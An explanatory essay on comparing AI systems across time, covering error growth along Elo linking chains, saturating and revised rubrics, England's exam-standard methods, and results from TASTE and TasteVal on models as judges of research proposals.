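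Linking corrects the level of the scale, but the estimated gaps between systems can still depend on which systems are in the pool. Bakshi and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena that the gap between two closely related models can look larger when they are compared directly than when both are compared with the same unrelated models. Adding a model's close relatives to the ranking can therefore change the estimated gaps even if no system has changed.

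### How error grows along a chain

Every link has some error. If ten links each have a standard error of 20 points and the errors are independent, the squares add up:

total standard error = √(10 × 20²) = 20 × √10 ≈ 63

The 95 percent margin is then about 124 points either way, so a system that appears 100 points better than one from ten links ago might be no better. Biases that point in the same direction at every link grow faster than this margin. If judges favor each new generation's style by 5 points, the bias reaches 50 points after ten links.

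Testers can shorten the chain by keeping some old systems in the pool. In Elo points, a link with n comparisons and a win rate of p has a standard error of about 174/√(np(1 − p)). Suppose two systems are really 1,000 points apart, and the testers can afford 3,300 comparisons, split equally among the links:

| Links | Gap at each link | Win rate at each link | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
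| 10 | 100 points | 64% | 63 points |
| 5 | 200 points | 76% | 35 points |
| 2 | 500 points | 95% | 27 points |
| 1 | 1,000 points | 99.7% | 54 points |

Comparing each system only with its immediate predecessor gives the least precise estimate. Comparing the oldest system directly with the newest isn't much more precise, because the estimate depends on about ten losses. Comparing both with a single system halfway between them gives the most precise estimate in this case.

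Long links are also more sensitive to careless judging. Suppose two systems are 1,000 points apart and judges mistakenly reverse 1 percent of their verdicts at random. A direct comparison will show a lead of about 750 points, while two links of 500 points each will show a total of about 940.

Artificial Analysis avoids part of this problem in GDPval-AA by fixing the rating of one DeepSeek model, so new models can't push all the older ratings down, as D and E did to C. But a lucky or unlucky run of results for the DeepSeek model shifts every other rating relative to it. The fixed rating alone also doesn't make ratings comparable across versions of the ranking. A rating on version 2.1 is comparable with one on an earlier version only if some of the same models have ratings on both and the judges value the same things.

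### When a fixed rubric runs out

If judges apply a fixed rubric in the same way over time, old and new systems can be compared by their scores, without head-to-head comparisons to link them. This is because the rubric's criteria don't depend on which systems are tested. Once most systems get full marks, the rubric is no longer useful for comparing them.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, shows how quickly models can reach the top of a fixed test's scale. When it launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent, according to R&D World. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with an OpenAI-specific adapter that preserves hidden reasoning between steps. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, which makes the test, had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, but Astra needed about half as many as the median person.

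Other fixed standards have lasted longer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of the models led Epoch's index of general capability.

Revising a measure changes the scores of old systems as well as new ones. On the day it launched Astra, OpenAI revised its figures for how often two models hallucinate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The revision lowered the rate from 4.2 to 2 percent for Astra and from 12.2 to 9.4 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate is 2.9 times Astra's in the original figures and 4.7 times in the revised ones. Comparing Sol's old figure with Astra's new one would give 6.1 times.

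Revising a rubric requires the same care. Suppose last year's system scored 60 on the old rubric and its successor scores 58 on a harder one. If the old system's saved answers score 45 on the new rubric, the successor is 13 points ahead. The successor would have scored 73 on the old rubric only if the revision lowered both systems' scores by the same 15 points. If the new criteria penalize faults that only the old system had, 73 is too high an estimate.

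### A stable core and a changing layer

One proposal is to split the rubric into two sets of criteria. The core set stays the same for years to provide a continuous record, while the second changes as often as needed to distinguish between current systems. Shao and colleagues' training method similarly keeps its starting criteria permanently while adding and removing others.

To measure progress, the fixed core and the changing layer need separate scores. For example, one system might score 90 on the core and 60 on the changing layer, an average of 75. The next might score 95 on the core and 40 on a new, harder layer, an average of 67.5. The average falls even though the second system did better on the core, the only part that stayed the same.

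Testers can choose the core by checking where each criterion comes from. Chen and colleagues distinguish criteria based on the task, on models' observed behavior, and on outside knowledge such as laws or professional guidelines. A criterion about the correct treatment for a burn suits the core, because the treatment doesn't change when a new model appears. A criterion based on how current models behave suits the changing layer, since the next models may behave differently.

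The core will eventually saturate too. Testers can still use it to check whether a new system has lost an ability or broken a safety requirement, but not to measure improvement. The core also reflects what people thought important when they wrote it, so if systems become much better at something else, the improvement will show up only in the changing layer, which has no long record. Testers can score the same answers with each new layer and the one before, but this creates another chain of comparisons whose errors add up.

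### How England maintains exam standards

England's exam boards write new GCSE and A-level papers every year. They can't reuse questions or try them out beforehand, because the questions might leak. So when marks rise, the boards can't tell from the marks alone whether the students were better or the paper was easier.

Their main method for setting grade boundaries, known as comparable outcomes, starts from students' earlier results. For GCSEs these are test results from the end of primary school. Curcin, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Improving awarding*, a report for the exam regulator Ofqual, explain how the boards use a past year to predict how students with given earlier results will do. Suppose that in the past year, 80 percent of students with high earlier results and 30 percent of those with low ones got at least a grade 4. If 60 percent of this year's students have high earlier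 results, the prediction is:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

The board then looks for the mark that about 60 percent of this year's students reached. Unlike Harvard's cap on A's, this method allows for a stronger or weaker group of students. It also protects the first students to take a new qualification, who often do worse because their teachers don't know it well.

The weakness is the assumption that students with similar earlier results should get similar grades. If teaching improves and everyone writes better essays, the boundary rises with the marks, and the share of students getting each grade stays about the same. Examiners do check the proposed boundary by reading scripts near it, but the statistics determine which scripts they see, so Curcin and colleagues don't regard these checks as independent evidence.

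In English and maths, another source is the National Reference Test, which a sample of students takes every year shortly before their GCSEs. The questions are secret and stay largely the same, so a change in results can show a change in what students can do. Ofqual's web page for *Improving awarding* mentions the test as evidence of such changes. The test relies on the questions staying secret, each year's sample representing the country, and students trying equally hard even though the result doesn't count toward their grades.

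### Comparing scripts from different years

For other subjects, Ofqual looked for evidence in the scripts. Curcin and colleagues ran pilots in which judges compared scripts from two years without seeing the marks, which put both years' scripts on one scale of quality. Suppose a B required 62 marks last year, and last year's scripts with 62 marks are at 0.4 on this scale. If this year's scripts at 0.4 typically have 58 marks, the boundary for a B should now be 58.

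The method worked best in English language, where each script was in about 25 comparisons. The scale's reliability and its correlation with the original marks were both at least 0.9. With only 10 to 12 comparisons per script, reliability was between 0.7 and 0.8. The judges didn't consistently favor the more recent year. One version concentrated on scripts close to the grade boundaries and failed to produce a convincing scale, perhaps because such scripts are hard to tell apart. An AI ranking that keeps only the leading systems could have the same problem.

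The judges also had to allow for the difficulty of the papers, since a decent answer to a hard question can show more skill than a good answer to an easy one. They described sensible ways of doing this, but many thought the two papers were similar in difficulty whatever the final results showed. Curcin and colleagues consider some error of this kind unavoidable.

*A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement* (Benton, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes a quicker version that compares most scripts only once, each with a script from the other year. A statistical model then finds the difference in marks at which scripts from the two years are equally likely to be judged better. If this year's scripts reach that point with four fewer marks, this year's paper was four marks harder. A typical exercise took about 30 hours of judging, compared with 46 to 140 hours for designs that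 used each script many times. The exam board OCR used comparisons to help set grade boundaries for seven papers in autumn 2020, when the pandemic had left it without the usual statistics.

In 13 pilots, the boundaries from comparisons differed from the real ones by at most 8 percent of the available marks, and the average difference was 1 percent. Benton and colleagues point out that this agreement makes the results plausible but doesn't prove them correct, because the real boundaries came largely from comparable outcomes. The method estimates the difference in difficulty between two papers to within about 4 percent of the marks. Over ten yearly links, a margin of 4 percent would grow to about 13 percent, or 10 marks on an 80-mark paper.

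### Which assumptions fail for AI

The comparable outcomes method relies on the abilities of a large group of students changing slowly, and AI developers have no such group. They could try to predict a model's results from the computing power used to train it, but better training methods produce more capable models with the same computing power, and testers want to measure that improvement.

AI ability can also jump within months. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models plan experiments in AI research. On eight tasks, the model being tested designed the experiments and the same coding agent always ran them. A model gets a rating of 2 if its experiments need half as much computing as an expert's to reach the same score. From 2023 to December 2025, the best models' ratings doubled about every 14 months. Since then they have doubled about every 3 months (95 percent confidence interval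 1.7 to 5 months). An examiner who assumed that this year's models were about as good as last year's would have set grade boundaries that hid this change.

How sudden the change looks depends on the scale. Sherburn found no acceleration when using the models' final scores on the same tasks instead of the computing they saved, with performance doubling every 14.6 months. Fixed tasks and a fixed human baseline make results from different years comparable, but they don't determine which scale to use for the rate of progress.

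A secret test with the same questions every year suits AI better. The same model can take it again, and testers don't need a representative sample of students. Keeping the questions secret is harder, though, because outside testers usually have to send them to a company's servers. Sherburn doesn't release TasteVal's tasks, to keep them out of training data.

Comparisons across years are also easier with AI than with school exams, as long as both systems can do the same tasks, because judges don't have to allow for one exam paper being harder. Judges still have to be able to recognize good work. It is safer to assume they can in a school exam, where examiners usually know much more about the subject than the students do.

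### Judges weaker than the systems they judge

Suppose experts would prefer a new system's work to the old system's in 75 percent of comparisons, a lead of 191 Elo points. A weaker judge who notices only some of the improvements might prefer it in 55 percent, a lead of 35 points. If the judge misses a larger share of the improvements with each generation, progress will appear to slow even if the systems are improving as fast as before. Rubric scores can level off for the same reason if the judge can't tell whether an answer meets the harder criteria.

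Exam boards check their markers by seeding, which Walland and Benton describe as putting scripts that senior markers have already marked into other markers' piles. The board can then keep checking the new marks against a known standard. AI testers can check a judge model the same way. But seeded answers from last year's systems only show whether the judge's standard has drifted. To find out whether the judge can assess stronger work, testers need stronger answers whose quality somebody has established in another way.

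Comparing systems over time is difficult when the work has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which developers hope to automate. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. A model is correct if it picks the proposal with the higher score.

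The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, and the others scored as low as 41 percent. No model was clearly better than chance, since random guessing on 92 pairs can score anywhere from about 40 to 60 percent. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would be right 77 percent of the time. Several models released after Fable 5, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, scored lower than it did. This gives no reason to expect judging to improve automatically with general ability, though there are too few pairs to show that newer models are worse judges.

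Most of the models in the original test were newer than the one that wrote the proposals, so they weren't weak judges in the ordinary sense. They would probably not be better at judging proposals from a system stronger than themselves.

A low score on TASTE may also reflect a difference of opinion, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. The researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time before the discussions. A reader on LessWrong calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The best model did better than the human experts on TasteVal, where experimental results determine the score. Models may therefore be good at research but bad at predicting which proposals researchers will like.

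### Whether criteria help a weak judge

TASTE also provides some evidence on criteria. Baig and colleagues gave five models the pairs with and without the rubric that the researchers had used:

| Judge | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% |

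All five improved, but only two improved by much, and both stayed well below the human estimate. Judging proposals one at a time made little difference. With the rubric, Fable 5 got 58 percent right when it scored each proposal separately and 60 percent when it compared them. The information the judge had about the researchers' standard seems to have mattered more than how many proposals it was given at once.

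However, the model judges didn't always follow the rubric's instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When both proposals answered the same question, their explanations relied on that question in 42 percent of cases. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three more correct answers.

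The reasons the researchers disagreed with each other suggest how much a better rubric could achieve. Baig and colleagues attribute 21 percent of the disagreements to different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count, which a rubric can settle by setting weights. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and 9 percent came from one researcher not knowing about earlier work. A rubric can settle these last two kinds of disagreement only if its author already knows the answer.

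Earlier evidence also suggests that rubrics shift much of the difficulty of judging to whoever writes them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same judges did far better with rubrics written by people than with rubrics they wrote themselves. A weak judge can check whether an answer recommends the right dose once an expert has written that dose into the rubric. If a system proposes a treatment that no expert has thought of, the rubric has no item for it, and someone still has to find out whether the treatment works.
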